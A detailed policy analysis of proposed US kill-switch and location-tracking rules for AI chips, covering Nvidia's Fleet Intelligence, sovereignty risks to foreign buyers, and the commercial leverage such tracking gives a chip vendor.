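Huizenga's June 2026 amendment drops the item on modifying chips, and under it the Secretary "may" require enhancements, so a disabling mandate is less likely but still possible. Commerce would still study "any other method" it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, and the kill-switch clause would not stop Commerce from requiring a disabling function. The amendment also leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact, and BIS can already attach conditions to export licences.

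Several descriptions of the clause make it sound stronger than it is. The CAIS Action Fund writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and FDD Action writes that the clause "ensures" that required mechanisms don't affect how chips function. CSIS interprets the draft bill as prohibiting features that disable a chip "without due process", a phrase that appears in neither Cotton's bill nor the two House texts. The clause would still give a chip's owner a useful argument about what Congress intended. A real ban would need wording such as "the Secretary may not require", and nobody who supports the bill because it bans kill switches should object to adding that wording.

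If the two chambers adopted Cotton's version, it would restore the original study clause and the duty to act on the study. Foster's plan for next year would skip the study. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and disable the GPU if the licence lapsed.

### China's complaint and Nvidia's answer

The dispute over the H20 made these proposals an international issue. Nvidia had designed the chip, a less powerful data-centre GPU, to comply with US limits on sales to China. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington said it would allow sales to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature.

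It was true that members of Congress had proposed location checks and that Cotton's bill called for a study of ways to modify smuggled chips. But a proposal for future chips is not evidence about the H20, and the regulator's announcement contained no technical evidence of a shutdown function. China was also promoting its own AI chips at the time, which gave it a reason to raise doubts about Nvidia's.

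Nvidia replied within days in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia meant the denial for customers in China and the word "should" for policymakers in Washington. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* noted that the pending bill wouldn't mandate kill switches, but that some policy experts feared location tracking would lead to more intrusive controls.

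The kill-switch clause was already in the July draft two weeks before the summons, so neither China's complaint nor Nvidia's reply can have prompted it. The dispute did little to establish what the H20 could do. Nvidia's denial is specific and public, and the company would suffer badly if someone exposed it as a lie, but Chinese customers had no independent way to confirm it.

Nvidia's post contrasted kill switches with "optional software features, controlled by the user", and gave diagnostics and performance monitoring as acceptable examples. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description at launch. It still can't stop a GPU, but it will no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds, which makes Nvidia's distinction harder to maintain.

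### Could attackers use a disabling function?

Nvidia's main argument is that a disabling function would make chips less secure. It would let someone other than the owner stop a chip, and an attacker who gained that power could use it too. If every chip had the same function, one flaw could put all of them at risk, and a flaw in the hardware might be impossible to repair. Nvidia calls such a switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

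The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes the same argument about the study clause. It warns that attackers could disable American chips in hospitals or critical infrastructure, which could endanger lives if the surrounding systems had no safe way to fail. It adds that old chips could stay vulnerable for years after the rules had changed.

Nvidia's post lists medical scanners, casino machines and game consoles, which fall outside Huizenga's amendment because it covers only chips for data centres. This narrower scope would reduce the danger but not remove it, because hospitals and airports also use data centres.

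The CAIS Action Fund responds that ping-based checks can't alter a chip's performance or stop it, even if somebody moves the chip, and that the checks would use the secure channels that already carry attestations. This is a good defense of location verification, but it doesn't rebut Nvidia's argument about disabling functions. The Fund doesn't try to rebut that argument, and it also opposes kill switches.

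Supporters of hardware controls argue instead that the danger depends on the design. CNAS (2024) describes a range from Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects the cryptographic keys on an iPhone, to designs that nobody should want. It recommends publicly funding research and exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. The Secure Enclave shows that a locked component can make a device safer. But the example supports only part of the case, because the Secure Enclave mainly protects the owner's secrets from other people, whereas an export licence would let other people overrule the owner.

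Nvidia's firmware signing keys are already a central point of failure. Someone who stole them could write harmful firmware that a GPU would accept as genuine, though they would still have to get it onto the machine. Hackers who broke into Nvidia in 2022 leaked two of its code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to make malware look like Nvidia software. Those certificates were for Windows programs, not GPU firmware. The breach supports Nvidia's warning about central controls, but it also shows that the company already asks customers to trust some of them.

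An attacker would gain most from a remote stop command, because anyone who could forge it could stop every connected chip within minutes, leaving the victims little time to react. Nvidia's argument is convincing against this design, but none of the licensing proposals described above depends on a remote stop command.

With expiring licences, someone who stole the licensing key could issue new licences but couldn't cancel those already on the chips. To stop chips, an attacker would have to block renewals or find a flaw in the licence check. In the 90-day example, a week-long attack on the renewal server would stop about 1,270 of the 16,384 GPUs if each waited until its last day to renew, and none if they renewed 30 days early. A flaw in the check would be worse, since it might let an attacker make valid licences look expired across the whole fleet. Engineers could fix the flaw if the check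 runs in firmware, but perhaps not if it is built into the chip's circuits.

Foster suggests splitting the licensing key among six countries, any four of which could issue a licence. An attacker would then need four shares to forge one. But three countries could block renewals by refusing to take part, and an attacker could do the same by knocking three countries' systems offline. Requiring only three shares would make renewals harder to block, because four countries would have to refuse, but it would make licences easier to forge.

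## How much would remote disablement threaten a foreign customer's sovereignty?

Remote disablement would be a serious threat to a country that ran essential services on American chips and couldn't replace them quickly. Another government could disable hardware the country had already paid for, and could choose which institution to target. No such function is known in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, so foreign customers currently have more to fear from losing cloud services, which American companies can withdraw without tracking chips.

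Sovereignty here means a state's ability to keep essential computing running against another state's wishes. Politicians often use the word more broadly, to include data protection and support for local technology firms.

### Watching through a hub and cutting off access

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can use economic ties to coerce others. Many global networks grow around a few hubs because newcomers gain most by joining the one most others already use. Leaving is hard because many members would have to move to a rival hub at once. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect").

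A state may be able to monitor others through a network without being able to cut them off from it. The United States and its allies could do both through SWIFT, the messaging service that banks rely on for international transfers, provided they agreed with one another. On the internet, the US government could make American companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it order them to cut other states off. By the same reasoning, a government that could see where chips are would need both the technology and a legal basis to disable them.

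An ordinary chip sale doesn't fit this theory well. Farrell and Newman distinguish hubs from an older kind of dependence, in which a country relies on a foreign supplier for a good and has no substitute. A GPU that works without contacting its maker belongs to the older kind, because the buyer needs Nvidia to get more GPUs but not to keep using the ones it has. Fleet Intelligence connects installed chips to a hub that Nvidia runs, which makes the panopticon effect possible. If the chips also had to renew an operating licence from Nvidia or a government, the chokepoint effect would apply to them too.

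### Four precedents

| Case | What stopped | Who acted | How fast | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Deere machinery, Ukraine, 2022 | Looted tractors and harvesters | Probably the dealer that owned them | By the time the looters tried to use them in Chechnya | Who sent the command |
| ASML machines, Taiwan, 2024 | Nothing so far | ASML, if China invaded | Unknown | Whether the remote shut-off exists |
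| Microsoft and the International Criminal Court, 2025 | The chief prosecutor's email | Microsoft or the court, because of US sanctions | Within about three months of the sanctions | Who disconnected the account, and under what pressure |
| Microsoft and Nayara Energy, India, 2025 | Email, messaging and access to data | Microsoft, because of EU sanctions | About ten days after the sanctions | Whether the sanctions required it |

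The Deere case is the closest to what supporters of chip licensing want, because the disabled machines were stolen. Russian troops took 27 machines worth almost $5 million from Agrotek, a dealer in occupied Melitopol. According to Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled*, GPS showed that some had travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the looters found they couldn't start the harvesters. The story comes from one contact who spoke to CNN. Farm Equipment, a trade publication, credits Agrotek with the lockout, but The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* notes that the reports don't identify who did it. CNN's contact also said that the looters had found consultants to work on the locks and could still sell the machines for parts.

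ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. In May 2024, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources saying that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could remotely disable the machines at TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, if China invaded Taiwan (Bangkok Post, *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*). ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. TNW (2024) adds that the shutdown would reportedly work through the software updates that the machines need during maintenance. TSMC may well approve of the arrangement, since its chairman had already told CNN that an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable".

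Bloomberg's sources also said that the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML can therefore already disable them by withholding parts, and a remote switch would let it do so somewhat faster. GPUs need much less support from their maker, so a remote switch would increase Nvidia's power over its customers far more than it would increase ASML's.

The other two precedents involve services rather than machines, but they are better evidence of how a vendor behaves under legal pressure. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a few months after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the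 process that resulted in the disconnection" and had never suspended its services to the court, which leaves it unclear who disconnected Khan.

In February 2026 a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, gave British MPs a clearer answer, saying that the court had made the decision to disconnect the account, according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft then apologised and asked the committee to correct the record, as The Register's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reported. According to Krytyka Polityczna's *At America's mercy. What if Trump ordered us to turn off Gmail?* (2026), the Dutch press had found that Microsoft explicitly suggested what the court should do, and that the whole organisation's email might otherwise have been at risk. If that is right, the court had little choice, so it hardly matters who disconnected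 the account.

Relations between the court and Microsoft broke down further in September 2026, though accounts differ on which side ended the cooperation. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that the court stopped using Microsoft's software to prepare for more sanctions. Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew because of US restrictions. In early October, Washington imposed new technology sanctions on the court. According to Finnish outlet Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), these make the court's daily work much harder, partly by blocking Microsoft services. The court had presumably not finished moving away from Microsoft.

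Nayara Energy owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. The EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it (figure from WorldECR, 2025). According to Rediff (2025), Microsoft suspended Nayara's services on Monday 28 July and restored them at 10 a.m. on Wednesday 30 July, shortly before a hearing in the Delhi High Court. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data despite having "fully paid-up licences" (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). During the suspension, it turned to Rediff itself, an Indian internet company, for its communications (Outlook Business, *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*).

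The court never decided whether Microsoft was entitled to suspend the services. It recorded that the immediate problem was over and allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred. Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, while Microsoft said in Metro Vaartha's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* that it was discussing continued service with the EU. Nayara cut output at its refinery that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners ending their contracts, not to the loss of email.

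Microsoft, an American company, cut off service to Nayara, an Indian one, over a European rule. A chip vendor may likewise follow the law of any large market where it does business, so an owner that considers only US law would underestimate the risk. India had some leverage because Microsoft has many customers there, and Microsoft restored the service before it had to defend itself in court. A small country where a vendor sells little couldn't count on the same result.

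### What a state can already lose

Chip tracking is only one source of dependence. A government that wanted to harm another country's computing could already restrict several things, though most of these restrictions would take effect slowly.

| What the customer loses | How soon it hurts | Can the sender single out one institution? | Does it stop hardware the customer owns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Months, as demand outgrows the existing fleet | Partly, because resellers may fill the gap | No |
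| Spare parts and repairs | Months to years | Partly | Only as chips fail |
| Drivers and security fixes | Months to years | Not easily, because copies of software circulate | Rarely |
| Cloud services | Minutes to days | Yes, down to one user's account | No, the provider owns it |
| Renewal of a chip's operating licence | Days to months | Yes, down to one chip | Yes |
| A remote stop command | Minutes | Yes, down to one chip | Yes, if connected |

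A rough calculation shows how much speed matters. Suppose that 9% of an operator's GPUs fail each year, which is about what the hardware faults in Meta's Llama 3 training run would imply if every one had been permanent. Without any spares, the share still working after three years would be

0.91³ ≈ 75%,

and it would take more than seven years to fall to half. With the 90-day licences in the earlier example, half the fleet would stop within 45 days. In seven years a country could find another supplier, or perhaps build up its own. In 45 days it would struggle to get replacement servers delivered, let alone move its software onto them.

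Remote disablement would also be easier to target than a ban on new chips. A ban affects every buyer in a country, including those the exporting government would rather not harm. With a key in each chip and a registry of holders, that government could disable a defence ministry's GPUs and leave a bank's running. But the registry would have to correctly identify each chip's user. If the ministry rents from a neocloud, the registry may list only the neocloud, and the exporting government would have to stop other tenants' work too or find out which servers the ministry uses. Nvidia has reportedly demanded neoclouds' customer lists, which would make those servers easier to identify.

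American cloud companies can already cut off individual customers quickly. Some governments buy their own chips partly to avoid that risk, and remote disablement would remove much of this benefit. Milward reassured MPs that Microsoft's British data centres are "not on wheels", which is a fair answer to the worry that Microsoft might leave. But a data centre's location offers little protection if someone abroad can stop the machines inside it.

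### Hospitals, ministries and training runs

A hospital may need only a server or two, for example to analyse scans or write up consultations. If the servers stopped, patients could face delays within the hour. Staff could usually go back to working without AI, so the danger depends on how many of the people who used to do the work are still employed there. Because the hospital needs so few servers, it could also rent replacements fairly easily, provided that health-privacy rules allow it to send records to another provider.

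Government computing is harder to move because a ministry can seldom put classified files or tax records on a foreign cloud at short notice, even if it needs only a few dozen GPUs. It is also the most useful target for a state that wants a political concession, because stopping a tax office puts pressure on the government without causing the outrage that deaths in a hospital would. The nearest precedent is the International Criminal Court (ICC). *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* reports that the 2025 sanctions slowed the prosecutor's office at first but didn't stop its investigations. The court was backing up its evidence in case Microsoft had to withdraw altogether.

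For a company training a model, the main loss would be time and money. Checkpoints preserve most of the work, so the company could resume where it stopped. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 16,384 idle GPUs cost

16,384 × $2 × 24 ≈ $786,000 a day,

whereas a hospital's idle server with eight GPUs costs $384. The cost of idle chips is clearly a poor guide to the harm. A delayed training run threatens sovereignty, in the sense used here, only if the state needs the finished model for something essential. But a training cluster would be the hardest of the three to replace, since few providers have thousands of connected GPUs free. A hospital or a ministry could keep a few spare servers from another manufacturer at modest cost, and a developer could not sensibly keep a spare cluster.

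### Would anyone use it?

The first argument for treating the threat as grave is that sanctions law can make a vendor cut customers off against its will. American companies that provide technological services to people under US sanctions risk fines, and their staff risk up to 20 years in prison. Renewing a chip's licence would very probably count as such a service. Once a ministry was under sanctions, the vendor's lawyers would stop the renewals, even if nobody ordered a shutdown. Lawyers also tend to be cautious, and *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* warns of "overcompliance", in which companies withdraw more than the sanctions require. The Nayara suspension may have been an example.

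A disabling function could also influence a government even if nobody used it. A government that knew its hospitals and tax offices relied on chips whose licences had to be renewed might give way in a trade dispute before the other side made any threat. Outsiders would see only the concession, so the absence of shutdowns would not prove that the function had been harmless.

The opposing argument is that remote disablement would add little to the threat, because using it would destroy the seller's market. Milward told MPs that if Microsoft willingly cut off its customers, "we would not have a business for very long". He added that technology is one of America's greatest exports, so Washington has strong reason to keep selling it. Disabling one ministry's chips would warn every other buyer, and the United States would lose the influence it gains from their dependence. It can already do great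 damage by withholding cloud services and new chips. If it is too prudent to do that to a country, it would probably be too prudent to disable that country's GPUs.

Fear of remote disablement can reduce sales even if it has never happened. CSIS compares AI chips with the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have recently decided against or reconsidered. Their reasons included rising costs, a wish for autonomy and fear that the US could control the jet through its software, although nobody had disabled one.

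This argument is convincing about companies, and Nvidia's own opposition to kill switches supports it. It is much weaker about governments, which don't bear the seller's losses. When Milward made his case, the MP Charlie Maynard replied that the US government has "a much bigger stick" than anybody else to use on Microsoft. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, pointed out that Washington had recently threatened Greenland, which belongs to an ally. Export controls are stronger evidence. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. Washington thought the restriction was worth that loss, at least for a few months.

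Commercial concerns also failed to prevent a cut-off of the ICC. According to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, some governments had warned Washington that sanctions on the whole court would hurt American companies. The new sanctions came anyway, more than a year after reports that Trump was considering court-wide measures. The delay suggests that something, perhaps the warnings, held Washington back for a time. But the court is an unusually easy target because it buys little, has no army and cannot impose tariffs. Disabling a German or Indian ministry's chips would invite much greater retaliation.

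In an interview with Anderson (2026) in *US sanctions*, Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, says he thinks Washington may see the court as "an institutional pilot". The October sanctions fit that idea, but they fit simple hostility to the court just as well. On this evidence, the seller's interests protect large and friendly customers fairly well in normal times. They offer much less protection to a small institution that the White House dislikes, or to any country in a serious crisis with the United States, which is when sovereignty over computing would matter most.

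### What governments and operators have said and done

European governments are trying to buy more American chips while depending less on American technology. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also agreed to work towards security requirements in line with Washington's, to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The statement doesn't mention location checks, but it would make it awkward for Europe to refuse to discuss them.

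By contrast, the Khan affair strengthened European fears that Trump could use a "kill switch" on digital services, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. In October 2025 the ICC confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, open-source software from a company that the German government owns. That December, Dutch ministers told parliament that they were talking to the court's suppliers to prevent overcompliance. After the sanctions of October 2026, Finnish researchers told Demokraatti that this could be the moment when Europe really starts to reduce its dependence. European substitutes exist for the office software and cloud services involved in these cases, but Nvidia's GPUs would be much harder to replace.

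The British government was more cautious at first. In July 2025 it declined to comment on Khan's email because it understood that Microsoft had strongly denied blocking the account (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft*, 2025). By February 2026, Byrne was asking Microsoft whether the White House might one day suspend cloud services the way it now imposes tariffs. Microsoft offered a service that can run disconnected for a time and a contractual promise to defend government customers in American courts. In an emergency, the disconnected service would be more useful, since a lawsuit could take months. But it would help much less if the chips themselves needed regular permission to run.

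India's foreign ministry responded to the EU's measures against Nayara by repeating that India doesn't recognise unilateral sanctions. Nayara still lost its email service and had to go to court. An Indian owner of AI chips would face a similar problem if a foreign vendor stopped renewing the chips' licences. Nayara moved its communications to a local supplier in a couple of days, but the chip owner could not find a local supplier of comparable GPUs that quickly.

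Gulf states have mostly accepted American conditions in return for chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its national-security rules more closely with Washington's, including protections against diversion. That November, the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Both governments evidently consider a chip shortage more dangerous than American oversight, but accepting reporting requirements doesn't mean they would accept remote disablement.

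Malaysia and Singapore have used their own laws against chip diversion. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, alleging that they had lied about who would use the servers. This approach threatens sovereignty the least because local authorities keep the evidence and make the decisions. Both countries were still covered by the BIS licence requirement of November 2026.

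In the first days after Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement, operators and the trade press concentrated on practical matters. Rudometkin, whose American firm sells servers in Malaysia and so has an interest in keeping sales moving, told Martin that he feared the new US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", but that he was "all for it" if the extra checks got chips to the right people. In France, Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) observed that control of Nvidia's GPUs would no longer stop at the border. In Germany, Seyfferth's *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (2026) concentrated on the data the service collects and what cloud tenants should clarify. Those priorities are sensible while the software can only read data. Foreign customers would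 have reason to reconsider them if Nvidia or Congress required chips to get permission to run over the same connection.

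## Could a chip vendor use tracking for commercial control?

A chip vendor could use tracking for commercial control even without a kill switch. A neocloud that needs more GPUs next year has good reason to do what its supplier asks, and tracking lets the supplier check whether it has. Nvidia already decides which neoclouds get chips, and through Fleet Intelligence it can see how some of them use their chips. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has used this data for commercial advantage, but its customers could not easily tell if it had.

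### One company in four roles

Nvidia makes the chips and writes their firmware, so it decides what a chip can report. It certifies the device keys, which lets it decide which chips count as genuine, and it runs the service that verifies attestations, which lets it decide which firmware versions pass. It also allocates supply, so it could reward or punish customers for the results.

If 2,000 of a neocloud's GPUs failed a check because their firmware was out of date, an independent verifier could only report the failure. Nvidia could also move the neocloud down the queue for its next generation of chips. The neocloud would not know whether it had lost its place because of the failed check or for another reason, such as placing a large order with AMD.

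Nvidia had most of this power long before Fleet Intelligence existed, because it knew what its customers had ordered and could refuse to sell to them. Tracking adds current knowledge of what customers do with the chips after delivery.

### Monitoring as a condition of partner status

On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware cited a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia must register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Nvidia was not immediately available for comment. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a requirement for all non-US neoclouds, which makes the report more believable, although the announcement didn't mention partner status.

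The stated purpose is to stop smuggling, and the circumstances support that explanation. The US government was pressing Nvidia over the diversion of chips through Southeast Asia, and the condition reportedly applied there first. If Nvidia had mainly wanted commercial data, it would have had more to gain by starting with the large American neoclouds.

Requiring telemetry has a commercial effect, whatever its purpose. Partner status carries Nvidia's endorsement, which helps a young cloud company win customers and probably loans. A provider that refuses to send telemetry loses that endorsement, whether it is hiding smuggled chips or protecting its business records. Nvidia also receives utilisation and power readings that an export audit doesn't need.

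### Favouring compliant or loyal buyers

Nvidia already favours buyers who comply with its export-control policies. The company cut its list of approved customers by more than half after visiting data centres, checking contracts and interviewing end users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, which cites the Financial Times. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* notes that an innocent operator in Malaysia or Singapore could lose its place because of a shareholder it can't easily explain. The operator could reapply, but Nvidia has not published the criteria.

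The conditions can also change quickly. In early November, Nvidia was telling cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to an FT report relayed in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). By 26 November, after the new remote-access rule, some sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, according to CNBC reporting relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A neocloud with 40% Chinese business would have met the first condition but failed the second less than a month later. The sellers' condition was stricter than the BIS rule, which requires a licence only above a threshold, though they may simply have been cautious.

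The evidence that Nvidia favours loyal buyers is much weaker. In 2024 Jonathan Ross, then head of rival chip company Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to competitors. Ross had an obvious interest in saying so, and Nvidia said at the time that it allocated chips fairly. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon and Google tip off Jensen Huang before announcing AI chips* relays a report that large cloud companies brief Nvidia's chief executive before revealing their own chips. This suggests that even the biggest buyers are careful not to offend Nvidia, but it isn't evidence that Nvidia has punished anyone.

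There is a precedent for tying partner benefits to loyalty. In March 2018, the website HardOCP reported that Nvidia's GeForce Partner Program required graphics card makers to reserve their gaming brands for Nvidia products. Nvidia denied that the programme stopped partners from selling rival cards, but cancelled it two months later, blaming misinformation.

Tracking could help Nvidia detect customers who buy from its rivals. Fleet Intelligence doesn't count AMD chips, but Nvidia could compare its count of a neocloud's GPUs with the customer lists it reportedly demands. If the neocloud's customers needed the equivalent of 20,000 GPUs and Nvidia counted only 16,384, it could ask who was supplying the other 3,600 or so. The neocloud might be short of chips, or it might have bought some from a rival.

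This matters more when chips are scarce, and Nvidia's control over supply may be weakening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Faisal reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 GPUs reached the resale market after the remote-access rule, and that the hourly rent for one fell about 7% in a month, to $7.19. A neocloud that can buy unsold servers elsewhere has less reason to fear losing its place in Nvidia's queue.

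But a surplus could increase Nvidia's power as a financial backer. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank for the industry. According to Faisal, Nvidia has disclosed up to $32 billion in potential purchases from neoclouds. These take effect only if the operator secures financing, deploys the equipment and gets Nvidia's approval, so a neocloud with idle GPUs and a large loan depends heavily on that approval.

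### Learning customers' spare capacity and plans

A chip vendor can use telemetry to see how busy a fleet is and a customer list to see who might use it. If 30% of a neocloud's 16,384 GPUs had been idle for a month, Nvidia would know before their next negotiation that about 4,900 GPUs had no tenants. Nvidia could then insist on stricter terms, or offer a competing neocloud's capacity to customers who were about to sign with the neocloud.

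Nvidia has a direct financial interest in such information. It has announced a new business model in which it takes a share of some cloud companies' revenue, which it says gives it a "usage-linked earnings stream". One of the first participants, Firmus, is building a campus in Batam, Indonesia, for up to 170,000 GPUs. Another, Sharon AI, is deploying up to 40,000.

SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) explains a related arrangement called a backstop. Nvidia guarantees a neocloud a minimum revenue on certain GPUs and in return receives part of any revenue above that minimum. Let *G* be the guaranteed revenue per GPU-hour, *R* the revenue the neocloud actually earns and *s* Nvidia's share. Then

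- if *R* is below *G*, Nvidia pays *G* − *R*;
- if *R* is above *G*, Nvidia receives *s* × (*R* − *G*).

For example, if Nvidia guaranteed a neocloud $3 per GPU-hour in exchange for 25% of any revenue above that, it would earn 25 cents per GPU-hour when the neocloud earned $4. If the neocloud earned only $2, Nvidia would owe $1 per GPU-hour, or about $393,000 a day for 16,384 GPUs. Any guarantor would want to know how much the chips were being used, so collecting usage data under these contracts is reasonable.

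The problem arises when Nvidia holds the same data on neoclouds that have no such contract. If two neoclouds compete for a tenant and Nvidia earns a share of revenue from only one, it profits when that neocloud wins. Knowing the other's spare capacity would help Nvidia steer the tenant. SemiAnalysis notes that a neocloud with a backstop can still rent to anyone. This limits Nvidia's control over tenants but not its incentive to favour some neoclouds.

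Nvidia has also tried to compete with its own customers. Gardizy and Holmes reported in The Information that Nvidia had proposed leasing Nvidia-powered servers inside the data centres of Amazon and other cloud providers, then renting them to AI developers itself. Some of those developers were among the providers' largest customers. The chip shortage created by ChatGPT's launch strengthened Nvidia's bargaining position during the talks.

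Nvidia's financial interest and its data collection are both documented, but the idea that it would use the data for commercial control is conjecture, and nobody has reported a case of it. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a rule keeping Fleet Intelligence data away from its sales and investment staff.

### Restricting resale and repair

A registry has to record a new holder when somebody resells a chip, so whoever runs it could delay or refuse the change. Some refusals would be legitimate, since smugglers get some of their chips through resale. But a vendor that ran the registry could also charge a transfer fee, or make used chips less attractive in order to sell more new ones. Lenders would lose too, because many loans to neoclouds use the GPUs as collateral and a lender may need to sell them quickly.

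Tracking could also give a vendor control over repairs. A replacement GPU has a different device key, so it won't match the registry until somebody updates the entry. If Nvidia accepted updates only from approved repairers, an independent workshop could fix a server correctly and the server would still fail its checks.

Nvidia is not known to have used tracking in either way. Faisal relays a report that Nvidia can take chips back if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. That would give it substantial power over chips a customer had ordered, but the power would come from the terms of supply, not from tracking.

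Nvidia has restricted how buyers use its products before. In late 2017, it changed the driver licence for its GeForce and Titan consumer cards to forbid data-centre use, except for blockchain processing. It said the cards were not designed to run around the clock there. That reason was plausible, but the clause also pushed commercial customers towards data-centre GPUs that cost several times as much. Nvidia had no easy way to see who was breaking the clause. Tracking would give it an easy way to detect breaches of any similar term covering data-centre GPUs.

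By 2021 Nvidia had reversed its policy on blockchain work. It added a mining limiter to gaming cards and sold a separate range of cards for miners. Nvidia said it wanted to leave more gaming cards for gamers, who were struggling to find any. The mining cards brought in about $550 million in the financial year to January 2022. They had no display outputs, so miners could not later sell them to gamers and undercut new cards. Neither the driver clause nor the limiter led to a known competition case.

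Deere, whose dealer apparently disabled looted machines in Ukraine, is the best precedent for a vendor using software to control repairs. Its modern tractors need software to diagnose many faults and to make some replacement parts work, and Deere has supplied the full version only to its authorised dealers. In 2023, it promised the American Farm Bureau Federation that farmers and independent workshops would have fair access to repair tools, and Colorado passed a law requiring manufacturers to provide them. The Federal Trade Commission and two states still sued Deere in January 2025, alleging that the restrictions let dealers monopolise repairs and charge more. In June 2025, a federal judge rejected Deere's attempt to end the case early but did not decide whether Deere had broken the law. The ruling still shows that controlling repair through software can bring a manufacturer serious legal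 trouble.

### Who can certify an Nvidia GPU?

Anyone can check the signature on an Nvidia attestation, because the keys needed to do so are public. To decide whether the chip should pass, a verifier also needs Nvidia's reference values, which show what genuine firmware and drivers look like, and Nvidia's confirmation that it has not revoked the chip's certificate.

Customers who use Intel Trust Authority still depend on Nvidia, because Intel's service relies on Nvidia's to check the GPU. Intel (2026) warns that if Nvidia's service is slow or unavailable, the request may fail and return no result. Customers who don't supply an access key for Nvidia's service have no guarantee of availability, and Nvidia may limit how many requests they can make.

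Intel can instead run a local verifier, which compares the GPU's evidence with the reference values without sending the evidence to Nvidia's attestation service.

| | Nvidia's service | Intel with Nvidia's service | Intel with a local verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the GPU's evidence with the reference values? | Nvidia | Nvidia | The local verifier |
| Does Nvidia receive the full evidence? | Yes | Yes | No |
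| Who supplies the reference values and certificate status? | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Can an outage of Nvidia's attestation service stop the check? | Yes | Yes | Less easily |

The local verifier therefore improves privacy and reliability, but Nvidia still controls what passes. If Nvidia stopped publishing reference values for a firmware version, a working GPU still running that version would fail with any of the three.

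A vendor could use this control to refuse mixed or rival equipment. For example, Nvidia might decline to certify a server that connected its GPUs through another company's network hardware, on the possibly valid grounds that it couldn't vouch for the combination. Intel documents an innocent limit of this kind in one version of its software, where a single unsupported GPU causes an error for the whole server. An operator would struggle to tell a technical limit like that from a commercial one.

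Product decisions already affect which chips can pass verification. Intel lists the H100 as supported for attestation, but NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence verifies only newer chips. There may be a good engineering reason for this, but if regulators treated passing Fleet Intelligence's check as the normal proof of compliance, H100 owners would have a reason to replace working chips.

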